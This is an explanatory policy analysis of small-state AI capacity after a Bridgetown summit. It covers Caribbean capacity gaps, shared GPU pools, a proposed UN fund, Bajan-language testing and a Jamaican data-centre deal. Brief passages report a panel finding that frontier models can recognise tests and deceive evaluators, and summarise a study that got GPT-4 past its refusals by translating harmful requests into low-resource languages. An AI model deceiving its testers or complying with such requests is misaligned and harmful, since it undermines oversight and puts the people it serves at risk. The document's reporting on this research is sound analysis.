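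Scholars credit Mottley more with changing the debate than with changing the system. Noah Zucker of the London School of Economics told Dialogue Earth that the Initiative had been "quite successful in changing the terms of the debate", with some marginal changes in practice. Rishikesh Bhandary of Boston University pointed out that many similar proposals were circulating, some of them older. *The Genesis of the Bridgetown Initiative*, a critical history published by the left-wing German foundation Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, calls it remarkable that "one page of text and deft diplomacy" had such an effect, but also stresses the wider context.

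The dates support a similar assessment of Mottley's influence. She probably got the World Bank to introduce disaster clauses sooner, since she had campaigned for them for years and helped convene the summit where the Bank announced them. She may have added pressure for more development bank lending, which the G20 was already considering. The IMF would almost certainly have opened its trust without her.

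### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most serious weakness in the comparison with AI is that governments own the development banks and the IMF, while frontier AI companies have private owners. Barbados has only a tiny vote in the World Bank and the IMF, but as a member it gave Mottley a way to take her demands to other members with the power to grant them. No coalition of finance ministers can vote to change how an AI company releases a model. The US and Chinese governments can regulate their own developers, but Barbados has no vote in either government.

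Disaster clauses also bind private companies. The investors who had to wait for Grenada's money included the American firms Franklin Templeton and T. Rowe Price. A small state might similarly ask an AI supplier to accept a standard contract term, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

But Grenada and Barbados won their clauses while restructuring debts they could not pay, when their creditors badly wanted a deal. An AI company does not need a market of 280,000 people and can refuse to sell on unusual terms. However, when Barbados refinanced the 2019 bonds in 2025, IFR reported that investors ordered 5.5 times the amount on offer, even though the new notes had clauses for disasters and pandemics. Private firms may therefore accept an unfamiliar term without a crisis once it has a track record and costs them little.

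Low cost seems to have mattered a lot in climate finance. Lenders accepted delays in repayment that still earned them interest, while rich governments resisted demands for grants and capital. If AI follows the same pattern, small states are more likely to get common definitions and shared incident reports than a well-financed AI capacity fund. But AI companies could resist even inexpensive requests more than lenders did, because a report on a failed model may help a competitor or a plaintiff.

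A disaster clause also needs a trigger that both sides trust. CCRIF can model the losses from a hurricane within days, and neither Grenada nor its bondholders control the result. Even so, the World Bank had to rewrite its trigger after borrowers complained. AI has no equivalent of CCRIF. If a hospital's AI system gives dangerous advice, the hospital and the supplier may disagree about whether the model was at fault, and the supplier will usually hold most of the evidence.

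Barbados's own record is another difference. In 2022 Mottley could show other governments a clause already in Barbadian bonds, but she has nothing similar for AI. Digitising old records, which she mentioned at the summit, is useful but does not show anyone how to test or control an AI system. Barbados could start to build a record by negotiating one good contract with a supplier and publishing the terms.

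The comparison holds best for diplomacy. Mottley again had Guterres as a partner and Macron as a supporter, and both helped her reach governments that Barbados could not easily have brought together alone. But Guterres is about to leave office, and Macron's term ends in May 2027. The World Bank took nine months to announce its first disaster clauses and another year and a half to make them broad enough to be useful, so an AI campaign on the same timetable would need new allies partway through.

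## The gap between AI risks and countries' capacity to manage them

Guterres told the opening session that countries' ability to manage AI risks "remains deeply unequal", according to allAfrica. The shortage of capacity that the Bridgetown organisers wanted to reduce has no common unit, unlike the climate finance shortfall, which Mottley could state in dollars when she campaigned on it. The main figure UN officials offered to support Guterres's claim was Gill's count of incident response teams.

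The capacity gap is the difference between the AI risks a country faces and its ability to manage them. Two countries with equally weak institutions can have very different gaps. If one keeps its hospital records on paper and the other has put them online and added an AI system to sort patients, much more can go wrong in the second. Barbados has been digitising its records for several years, so its gap will grow unless its defences improve. A country's gap can also grow without any change at home, as attackers abroad get better tools.

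### Four abilities

Managing AI risks takes at least four abilities: testing a model built elsewhere, regulating its use, detecting and containing an incident, and recovering afterwards. A country can be good at one of these and barely able to do another.

A government needs specialists in AI and security, a lot of compute and the developer's cooperation to test whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The same ratio of staff to population would give Barbados less than half a full-time post. Testing whether a model gives Barbadian patients good advice costs far less. It takes nurses, speakers of Bajan and someone who can design a fair test, and an ordinary paid account supplies the compute. The government also needs a legal right to run the test and publish the results, which it can write into the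 purchase contract.

Even rich governments struggle to assess AI systems. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, an article on the Scientific Panel's July report, quotes the Panel's finding that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel also found that frontier models can recognise a test and deceive the people running it. UN News (2026) reported that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. According to The Next Web (2026), the Panel saw a risk that poorer countries will be unable to inspect or audit systems they increasingly depend on.

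Regulation depends much more on lawyers, and on inspectors who already know hospitals or banks, than on compute. Much of the law may already exist. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises governments to start from voluntary industry standards and to use existing laws against harms such as unsafe AI systems. This suits a small state, because a health inspector can enforce a rule on patient safety whether the advice came from a person or a model. It works less well when the inspector cannot tell that a model was involved.

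New policies alone do not give a country the capacity to manage AI risks. More than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines already exist, The Next Web reports, and the Panel found that these are rarely tested to see whether they work.

Detecting and containing a cyber incident requires staff on duty at all hours. Keeping one analyst on duty takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays and illness raise that to at least five. The team also needs servers to store and search records of network traffic, a law that requires hospitals and banks to report attacks, and someone with the authority to order a system offline.

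Recovery from a cyberattack depends mostly on routine preparation. A hospital needs backups that an attacker cannot reach, enough clean equipment to rebuild its systems, and staff who can work on paper for weeks. The government needs the power to spend quickly and contracts that oblige suppliers to help.

### What the World Bank counted

Gill's comparison of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries with six in low-income ones does not match its source. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), high-income countries host more than 500 teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association of such teams. UN News paraphrased Gill, so the reporter may have mistaken six countries for six teams.

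The correct figures still show a large gap, but a much smaller one than "500 to six" suggests. There are more than 80 high-income countries, so they average about six teams each. Most developed countries have a separate team for each critical sector, as the World Bank (2025) explained in an earlier account of its cybersecurity work. About 25 countries are low-income, so roughly one in four has a team in FIRST.

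FIRST membership is also an imperfect measure. A team needs sponsors among existing members and pays an annual fee, so some working teams may not belong. But other counts give similar results. World Bank experts say 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. In FIRST's figures for 2024, 15 of 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, or 31 per cent, had at least one operational team, though some of those countries are not low-income.

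The numbers in the 2026 report come from a 2024 World Bank publication, so they are at least two years old. The source is probably the study by de Salins and Collett (2024) in *Digital First Responders*, which compared teams across regions and income groups. Some countries have made progress with the Bank's help, and its *Trust by Design* (2026) lists national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic among the results. Bhutan has fewer than a million people, so a small population does not rule out a national team.

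None of these counts measures how well a country can test or regulate AI. Incident response teams mostly deal with ordinary cyberattacks and long predate concerns about frontier models. Gill's figure is evidence about detection and containment, but it is only indirect evidence about the rest of the capacity gap.

### Barbados is rich but small

Barbados is on the favourable side of the World Bank's comparison because it counts as high-income. But income per head is a poor indicator of whether a country has enough specialists. If the five analysts needed for a permanent watch each cost $60,000 a year, the total of $300,000 would be about a dollar per person in Barbados and less than half a cent per person in Germany.

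Barbados can afford a dollar a head, but it would be harder to find five people with the right skills on an island of 280,000, and to replace them when a bank or a foreign employer hires them away. The same few people would probably also have to advise on buying AI systems, help write the rules and represent Barbados at meetings abroad. Comparing countries by income does not reveal this kind of shortage.

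Barbados has a reasonable legal foundation. Its Data Protection Act of 2019, which resembles the European Union's data protection law, created a commissioner and gives people rights over fully automated decisions about them. The Computer Misuse Act of 2005 makes hacking a crime. In 2024 the government introduced a bill to replace it, and critics objected that parts of the bill threatened free speech. Neither Act sets safety requirements for AI models. UN News and Xinhua mentioned no Barbadian AI law or national AI strategy in their summit coverage. Mottley had good reason to announce either if it was ready, so the omission is weak evidence that neither was.

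The country's financial regulators have at least begun to look at AI. They found no measurable evidence that it currently threatens the stability of Barbados's financial system, but they wanted closer monitoring of how firms use it (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). This is evidence against assuming that Barbados already faces a crisis, but it is less reassuring because the regulators were not satisfied with their view of the sector. Other industries are likely to know less about their own use of AI, since banks are among the most closely supervised businesses in any country.

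Less is public about incident response. The ITU has helped Barbados set up a national team, but it is unclear how many people work there or whether they cover nights and weekends. The need for such a team was clear in December 2022, when a cyberattack on the Queen Elizabeth Hospital, the island's main public hospital, forced staff to go back to paper.

Miles (2026) reported in October, in *Jamaica braces for cyber stress test*, that Jamaica's national team planned an exercise called CyberXJM26 to test the country's readiness. Jamaica has about ten times as many people as Barbados, which makes it easier to staff such a team. In a World Economic Forum survey, reported in Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF*, respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean had particularly little faith in their countries' ability to handle a major cyber incident.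 The survey measured opinion, and the region includes Brazil and Mexico as well as the islands.

Barbados can get some help from its neighbours. Three days after the summit, CARICOM (2026) announced that its security ministers had endorsed an updated plan against cyberattacks and cybercrime. The bloc's crime and security agency, CARICOM IMPACS, will coordinate the plan, which covers technical training and cooperation between police forces. The announcement does not mention AI. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries as members of a UN network of AI training centres, and Trinidad and Tobago is the only small island state among them.

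Some of the four abilities are much easier to share than others. Caribbean countries could design one test for medical chatbots and have speakers of each creole adapt it. They could copy each other's laws and contracts, and take turns watching networks overnight. Containment is harder to share, because someone on the island has to know the hospital's system and have permission to disconnect it.

### The Panel's brief and the evidence on languages

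*Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN Innovation Network's summary of the Scientific Panel's November brief, reports the Panel's conclusion that countries can build AI capacity without developing frontier models. Task-specific AI applications have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The Panel also found that compute, models and the number of people trained are incomplete measures of capacity, because a country also needs expertise, relevant data and institutions that can evaluate and govern the AI it uses. The number of incident response teams is an incomplete measure for the same reason.

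The Panel's main finding on safety was that models perform substantially worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can get round the safety protections more easily in some of them. It suggests that countries address this by building test sets with native speakers.

In *IrokoBench* (2025), Adelani and colleagues tested 16 models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge, using questions that people had translated into 17 African languages. The models did significantly worse in these languages than in English or French. The best open model, which a government could run on its own machines, reached 63 per cent of the best proprietary model's performance. With the models of that time, a country that chose an open model to avoid depending on a foreign company might therefore have given its people a worse service.

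*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 with 520 harmful English requests, using Google Translate to put them into other languages and to translate the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English and 53 per cent in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in several languages with little training data succeeded 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model and developers have had three years to fix the weakness, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems, but the Panel's brief indicates that the problem has not gone away.

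The evidence is thinner for Caribbean creoles. UN News named them among the languages in which models do worse, but gave no figures. Bajan may cause fewer problems than Zulu because so much of its vocabulary comes from English. Armstrong, Hewitt and Manning found some support for this in *JamPatoisNLI* (2022), where models learned a reasoning task from a few examples much better in Jamaican Patois than in languages unrelated to their training data. But the similarity to English can also hide errors. A model that mistakes a Bajan sentence for standard English may give a fluent answer to the wrong question, which is harder to notice than the obviously poor answer it may give in an unfamiliar language.

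To warn of the harm this can do, the Gates Foundation gave a hypothetical example. A model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters have broken as a statement that she has "thrown away water" (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). An English-speaking engineer who read only the translation might miss the mistake, which a midwife would see at once.

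A small government could test for such mistakes without much money. Suppose Barbados's health ministry asks nurses to write 400 messages describing urgent symptoms in standard English, and another 400 in Bajan. The chatbot recognises the emergency in 95 per cent of the English messages and 88 per cent of the Bajan ones. The margin of error on the seven-point difference is then

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.038, or about four points.

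The ministry could be fairly sure that the chatbot was worse in Bajan. With only 50 messages in each language, the margin of error would be about eleven points, and the same result could easily be chance. Running 800 short messages through a commercial model costs very little, so most of the cost is the nurses' time.

Nobody yet knows how far countries can reuse each other's tests. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), a policy brief on AI testing in developing economies, leaves open which tools need local adaptation and where countries need new ones. It recommends starting with easier work, such as checking how an organisation manages the AI it uses. For a hospital, that might mean asking who reviews a chatbot's mistakes and who can switch it off.

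### Does safety depend on inclusion?

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country has to understand and regulate AI systems to protect its people. This account relies on 谭's paraphrase in Chinese, so Mottley's exact words may have been more careful.

The obvious objection is that somebody else could provide the protection. American and European regulators certify the airliners that bring tourists to Barbados, and Barbadians benefit without having to employ their own aircraft engineers. If the few companies that build frontier models made them safe, perhaps everyone who used them would be safe too. Guterres said something close to this in July. According to the United Nations, he told the Global Dialogue that "safety travels with the technology" once countries share rules for testing AI, judging its dangers and deciding who is responsible.

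For the most extreme risks, the objection is largely right. If a model could help someone create a dangerous virus, the developer's safeguards would protect people in Bridgetown as much as people in San Francisco. Barbados could add almost nothing by building its own testing laboratory. Its best protection would be to persuade the countries where developers are based to regulate them properly, which is an argument for a say in the rules more than for technical capacity at home.

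But the comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. Independent regulators certify airliners, while AI developers still do many of their own models' safety assessments. An airliner also flies much the same over Barbados as over Florida, but a chatbot can be reliable in English and unreliable in Bajan, and local users will probably be the first to notice. Even in aviation, Barbados has to maintain the runway and run air traffic control.

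"Inseparable" is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it describes failures in local use well. Cyberattacks are in between, since developers can make them harder to carry out but only the victim can disconnect its network.

The word "inclusion" also covers both access to AI and the capacity to use it safely, and expanding access without capacity can make a country less safe. If donors paid for AI systems to sort hospital patients before anyone on the island could test them, Barbadians would have more access to AI but might be less safe, because a hospital without such a system faces no risk from a faulty one. This matters for the shared GPU pools and the capacity fund proposed at the summit, because money for compute alone would leave most of the four abilities unchanged. The World Bank similarly warns that importing AI tools is not enough and that countries must adapt them to local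 languages and institutions.

A state can rely on a foreign safety institute to test for dangerous capabilities and on a regional team for help after an attack. It still needs a few people of its own who can ask a supplier the right questions and recognise a bad answer.

### An attack on a hospital

A hypothetical cyberattack on the main hospital of an island like Barbados shows how the work of managing AI risks is divided. The World Bank describes several similar attacks that really happened. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after an attack with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's Claude model against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. With the help of widely available AI tools, hackers also got through 600 firewalls in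 dozens of countries, Amazon researchers found in 2026.

An attacker could ask an AI agent to find a way into a hospital's remote-access software. The World Bank reports that finding an unknown flaw and writing code to exploit it used to take days, and that AI can cut this to as little as a few minutes. The AI developer could refuse the request or close the attacker's account, but there is no account to close if the attacker has downloaded an open model and runs it privately. If the software company knows about the flaw, it can issue a fix, but the hospital's technicians still have to install it.

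If an attacker breaks into a hospital's network late on a Saturday night, copies the patient records and starts locking files, an analyst watching the network might notice within minutes. If nobody is on duty, a nurse finds out when the screens on the ward stop working.

The hospital's technicians now need to disconnect the network. This also cuts doctors off from test results and X-rays, so the hospital's director and a senior doctor have to agree first. If nobody has settled in advance who may give the order, the attacker gets more time. Staff then switch to paper. In a large country, ambulances could take new patients to another city, but an island with one main public hospital has few alternatives.

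On Sunday the national incident response team works out how the attacker got in and warns every other public body that runs the same software. It may ask for help from CARICOM IMPACS, the Jamaican team or a private security firm. The police ask the AI developer to keep its records and identify the customer. Because the company is abroad, a formal request may have to go through another country's justice system, which can take months. A contact who can be reached at the weekend would be very useful.

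The hospital also has to tell the data protection commissioner and the patients whose records the attacker copied. Over the following weeks its technicians rebuild the system from backups, and doctors check that nobody has altered the allergies or blood types in patients' records. The hospital should also retest any AI tools before reconnecting them, since they may depend on the damaged records. The health ministry has to find the money at once, whoever turns out to be liable for the harm.

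Finally, someone has to tell other countries what happened, because a hospital in Fiji, for example, may run the same software. The national team can share the technical details, but only the AI developer can explain how its model helped the attacker and why its safeguards failed. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for greater transparency about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua.

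The developer has an important part at the beginning and in the investigation. People on the island must do almost everything in between, which supports Mottley's view that a state needs some capacity of its own. But very little of their work requires AI expertise. Having tested its backups the month before would probably speed a hospital's recovery more than a new national AI strategy would.

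## Wider access to AI and its benefits

A country that manages AI's risks well may still benefit little from the technology. The Bridgetown organisers made access a separate item on the programme, and participants proposed ways to pay for it.

### Three meanings of sharing the benefits

People can use AI products that others make, as when a Barbadian hotel buys a chatbot. They can build or adapt systems themselves, for example by training an existing model on recordings of Bajan. Or they can receive part of the income from AI through taxes, royalties, shares or jobs.

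AI use in Barbados and local income from AI can grow independently. If every office in Bridgetown subscribed to a foreign AI service, more Barbadians would use AI, but the fees would go abroad. A foreign company's data centre might bring in rent and jobs without giving any local business better software.

The summit dealt with both using and building AI. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian minister, emphasized building when he spoke in New York in September. The Tribune reported that he wanted more development money to go into skills, so that people in small states could create technology rather than mainly consume it. Published accounts mention no proposal to share AI companies' income. The closest is an option for Guterres's proposed fund, under which technology firms would donate a tiny fraction of their transactions.

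### Shared pools of GPUs

According to Xinhua, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua did not report the pools' size, cost or location, and no plan for a Caribbean pool is known.

A pool would probably work like a university's supercomputer. Several governments would own or rent a cluster of GPUs in one place and share time on it. A researcher in Dominica would submit a job over the internet, and software would run it when her country's quota allowed. She would need a reliable connection but no GPUs of her own.

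Small states have a particular reason to share AI capacity. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres described a minimum AI capacity that every country should have, and expected it to be similar in scale everywhere at first. If every country paid a similar amount for it, the cost per person would be far higher in Barbados than in Ethiopia. He thought countries just starting out might do best with a little local compute, supplemented by cloud services, which are machines rented in someone else's data centre.

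### What a Caribbean pool might cost

Suppose the 15 full members of CARICOM, with about 19 million people, share 256 GPUs in 32 servers. Nobody at the summit is reported to have named a price, so the prices here are assumptions, roughly in line with 2025 equipment costs. The servers cost $400,000 each, or $12.8 million for all 32. Networking and storage add $3.2 million, and the building, cooling and backup power add $4 million. The total is $20 million, spread over five years.

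| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and building | $20 million over five years | $4.0 million |
| Electricity | 450 kilowatts all year at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour | $1.2 million |
| Staff | Ten people at $80,000 | $0.8 million |
| Repairs, software and internet links | Lump sum | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $7.0 million |

If users keep the GPUs busy 70 per cent of the time, the pool supplies 256 × 8,760 × 0.7, or about 1.57 million GPU-hours a year, at $4.46 each. Renting is cheaper whenever a cloud company charges less than that for a similar chip. In 2025 several companies charged between $2 and $4 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. If the machines were busy only 35 per cent of the time, each GPU-hour used would cost more than $8. On these numbers Caribbean governments should rent first and buy only when they know local users will keep the machines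 busy, unless they have a strong reason to keep data in the region.

If the pool were divided equally, each country would get about 105,000 GPU-hours a year, the same as 12 GPUs running constantly. If it were divided by population, Barbados would get about 23,000 and Haiti would get more than half of the pool. Adapting an open model for one ministry might take eight GPUs three days, or 576 GPU-hours, so even Barbados's share by population would be enough for about 40 such projects a year. A public chatbot that needed one eight-GPU server day and night would use 70,000 GPU-hours a year, three times that share.

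The Caribbean pool would be useful for adapting and testing models that others had built, but it could not produce a frontier model. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the pool would need about 20 years to supply that many.

### The proposed Global Fund

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could pay for a pool like this. His 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent", with little expertise and unreliable infrastructure, to "AI developers", which train large models. The Fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years helping a group of countries out of the lowest tier. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money voluntarily. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and the Fund could tie payments to results, as the Global Fund to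 Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does.

In New Delhi in February, Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the Fund and called it less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, UN Geneva (2026) reported. That is true of a company with more than $300 billion in revenue, such as Apple or Amazon. He expects most of the first recipients to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. If the 92 countries in those groups shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. The imagined Caribbean pool would cost $35 million over five years for 15 countries, or about 1 per cent of the Fund.

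Raising the money is the harder problem. One option in the report is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the top rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. Guterres pointed to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need nearly eight years to collect $1 billion. The ticket charge is also compulsory in the countries that apply it, while a technology company could stop donating at any time.

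Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if its government invested the same amount in AI capacity. This option would suit Mottley's experience better, because Barbados completed a similar swap for climate projects in 2024. But the government would have to spend the savings on AI, even if it would prefer to spend them on a hospital.

The Fund did not exist at the time of the summit. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the financing report as submitted. A year later, in Shanghai, Guterres said that he would soon present recommendations for the Fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres*. allAfrica still described the Fund as a proposal in November 2026, and no government or company is known to have pledged money. Most of the demands in Mottley's climate campaign that needed new public money failed, so the Fund is unlikely to raise $3 billion.

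Other donors may not fill the gap for islands. Guterres noted that an African summit had resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but that many such announcements had no identified source of money. Even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might receive nothing from the recent announcements.

Barbados might not qualify for much either. The Fund would choose countries by AI capacity instead of income per head, the criterion Mottley has fought in climate finance. But Barbados has a data protection law and decent internet connections, so the assessors might decide that it has already left the lowest tier.

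### Centres, skills and data

The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building is further along than the Fund. According to EconoTimes, Guterres said in Bridgetown that the network has 27 centres of excellence in five regions. In July he had said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. An earlier list included Trinidad and Tobago, but the EconoTimes report does not name the centres, so it is unclear whether any other small island state takes part.

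Member states are meant to offer centres that train people and pass on donated expertise, data and compute. A government can nominate an existing institute, so the figure of 27 does not measure how much new training people have received.

The evidence on training officials is weaker than the UN suggests. Guterres's financing report states that more than 87 per cent of graduates of a German programme in AI policy "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". An individual graduate cannot implement a national strategy, and governments that were already writing one were probably the keenest to send people. But the need is real. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and neither did 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

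Skilled workers may also emigrate, since a Barbadian engineer who learns to adapt models can earn more in Toronto. The financing report recommends incentives for graduates to stay and for emigrants to help from abroad.

Local data may be the best value. Suppose Barbados wants 100 hours of transcribed Bajan speech, each hour of recording takes six hours to transcribe, and transcribers earn $15 an hour. The work costs $9,000, or $18,000 if a second person checks everything. A single server in the imagined pool costs more than 20 times as much and will be out of date in five years, when the recordings will still be useful. The government would need the speakers' consent. It should also decide in advance whether foreign companies may use the recordings and what they must pay, since the fees would give Barbados a small share of the income.

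### Mottley's "own terms" and Smith's case for speed

Xinhua reported that Mottley wanted all countries to have the chance to build, test and use AI systems on their own terms. UN News had used the same phrase in July, when it summarised the Scientific Panel's view that countries need investment in infrastructure, education, expertise and institutions to govern and deploy AI "on their own terms".

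A more reasonable reading of "build" is that Barbados should be able to choose between suppliers, adapt what it buys, check that it works and change its mind, since no country of 280,000 people can build everything from the beginning. Macron went further at the General Assembly in September, calling for every region to have its own computing power and large language models and to be able to scrutinise the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That is ambitious for the Caribbean, but more realistic for a region than for a single island.

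Brad Smith of Microsoft called for AI to spread faster in the global South, but also admitted that it was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". The published account of his speech is one sentence long, so it is unclear what conditions he would attach. Microsoft sells AI services and cloud computing and would profit from faster adoption, which is a reason to check his argument. However, governments of poorer countries also want wider access.

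Smith and Mottley would probably judge success differently. If most Barbadians used Microsoft's products every day, AI would have spread as Smith wants, but Mottley would also ask whether Barbados could test and replace those products. Gill's comment on the Panel's first report supports her. According to the United Nations, he said that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist" and that elsewhere the technology can leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind. Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the UN's economic commission for the region similarly considers internet access essential but no longer enough.

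### Does faster spread make countries less safe?

Guterres's main message from the summit was that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". He was talking about how quickly models become more powerful, so his point need not conflict with Smith's, which was about how quickly people start using them. Developers could slow work on frontier models while poorer countries adopted models that have been in use elsewhere for a year or two. Those countries would then have more time to learn how the models fail.

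Rich countries could use caution as an excuse to keep the best systems for themselves. At the UN General Assembly, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

Within one country, there is a real trade-off between speed and safety, and it depends on how likely a system is to fail. Suppose an AI system in a clinic would prevent eight serious errors a year if it works, and cause twenty if it works badly for local patients. Nobody would notice the failure for a year, but a three-month test would reveal it. If the chance of failure is 20 per cent, the expected results in the first year are:

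- Immediate use: 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4 errors prevented.
- Testing first: 0.8 × 8 × 0.75 = 4.8 errors prevented.

Testing first prevents twice as many errors as immediate use. But if the chance of failure is only 5 per cent, immediate use prevents 6.6 errors and testing first prevents 5.7. The two options are equal when the chance of failure is about 9 per cent.

Smith's case is therefore strongest for systems that have a good record in similar places, and for systems that staff can run alongside the old method and ignore when they go wrong. It is weakest for a medical chatbot that nobody has tried in Bajan. Pooled testing would ease the trade-off, because a result from Jamaica might save Barbados some of the three months.

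### Jamaica's argument over data centres

Eight days before the summit, Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, announced that his cabinet had approved a memorandum of understanding on AI infrastructure with unnamed overseas investors, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI plans under scrutiny* (2026). The opposition People's National Party demanded that the government publish the document and put it before Parliament, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Opposition calls for disclosure of AI infrastructure MOU* (2026). Environmentalists and civil society groups also raised concerns.

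Holness gave more details on 4 December, in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Holness sheds light on AI infrastructure MOU* (2026). The investors would build a special economic zone around an AI "data campus", at a cost of several billion US dollars. He said the project could become Jamaica's largest private investment and create thousands of permanent jobs, but the memorandum was "purely exploratory". A government authority will spend six months examining the investors, the environmental effects and the national benefits before the cabinet decides.

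The project is mainly about income. Holness spoke of jobs and foreign exchange, and the newspaper reports no promise of compute for Jamaican universities or businesses. A large data centre near Montego Bay could work entirely for customers in Miami. If Jamaica also wants access, it could ask for a fixed share of the GPU-hours as a condition of the deal. One per cent of the GPU-hours at a very large campus might exceed the entire imagined Caribbean pool.

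The day before, Wayne Purboo, a Jamaican-born vice-president of Amazon, had urged the government to "clear the way". In the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI MONEY TRAIN* (2026), he compares AI infrastructure to a new road, which has costs but helps businesses create and move products. Amazon is one of the largest cloud companies, so he too has an interest in the outcome. His comparison also overlooks that a private data campus serves whoever pays its owner, while anyone can drive on a public road.

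Electricity is the most obvious objection. The government says the campus must not draw on the national grid, and Holness described a system of solar panels and batteries with natural gas as a backup. The reports do not include the campus's power use. If it needed 100 megawatts day and night, and Caribbean solar panels average a fifth of their maximum output, it would require about 500 megawatts of panels, covering roughly five to ten square kilometres. With fewer panels, gas would supply much of the electricity. Purboo wanted the project to be accompanied by an effort to cut electricity costs for everyone, but a campus separate from the grid would not do that by itself.

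A regional pool would be a much smaller problem. It would draw 450 kilowatts, about 0.3 per cent of peak demand in Barbados. The governments could also put it in Trinidad, where electricity is far cheaper. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would fall from $1.2 million to about $200,000.

People worry about data centres' water use because many centres cool their machines by evaporating water. Holness said that the Jamaican campus would use treated waste water in a closed loop, which reuses the same water. This is a good answer if the final design keeps to it, and the six-month review should check whether it does. Neighbours of data centres elsewhere have complained of a constant hum from fans and generators, and residents of Virginia have gone to court over sites there, including Amazon's.

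Upkeep is a more serious problem for a pool than for a private campus, whose owner has customers to pay for repairs. Even if a donor bought all the equipment, the imagined pool would cost $3 million a year to run and would need $16 million of new machines after five years. Guterres's Fund would be temporary, so Caribbean governments should agree on who pays in the sixth year before they accept any servers.

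Chip supply matters less at this scale, because an order for 32 servers is tiny and chips a generation old are good enough to adapt most open models. But the US government can restrict exports, and in 2026 it also temporarily restricted access to advanced AI models, which led to calls in India for more self-reliance. A pool would protect the Caribbean from such a decision only if it ran open models, since a government can keep copies of them on its own machines.

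Some dependence on vendors would remain. Even Britain, which has far more bargaining power than Barbados, faces it. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reported that the chipmaker would provide the compute over five years through its own cloud partners, and that nothing was yet agreed. At $50 million a year, the offer is worth seven times the annual cost of the imagined pool, but researchers who accept it will build their work around Nvidia's technology. Guterres's financing report suggests that companies could supply cheap services in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent. A small state can limit its dependence by asking for cash instead of credits, and by keeping its data and adapted models in formats that work on another company's machines.

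### Hurricanes and eye disease

Guterres listed weather forecasting among AI's benefits in Bridgetown, and it is probably the best example for a Caribbean island. Older forecasting models calculate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on a few chips. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported tests of its cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to a storm's actual position than those of a leading European system. Barbados is only 34 kilometres long, so an improvement of that size can determine whether the island prepares for a direct hit or only for rain. In early comparisons after the 2025 Atlantic season, the model also predicted storm tracks more accurately than the main American one.

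Barbados can get much of this benefit without building anything, because American forecasters already share their warnings with the region. The forecasters can also compare the AI model with older ones for every storm, which makes rapid adoption fairly safe. Local capacity matters for the next step, working out which streets a storm surge will flood, because that takes measurements of the coast that a foreign company is unlikely to have.

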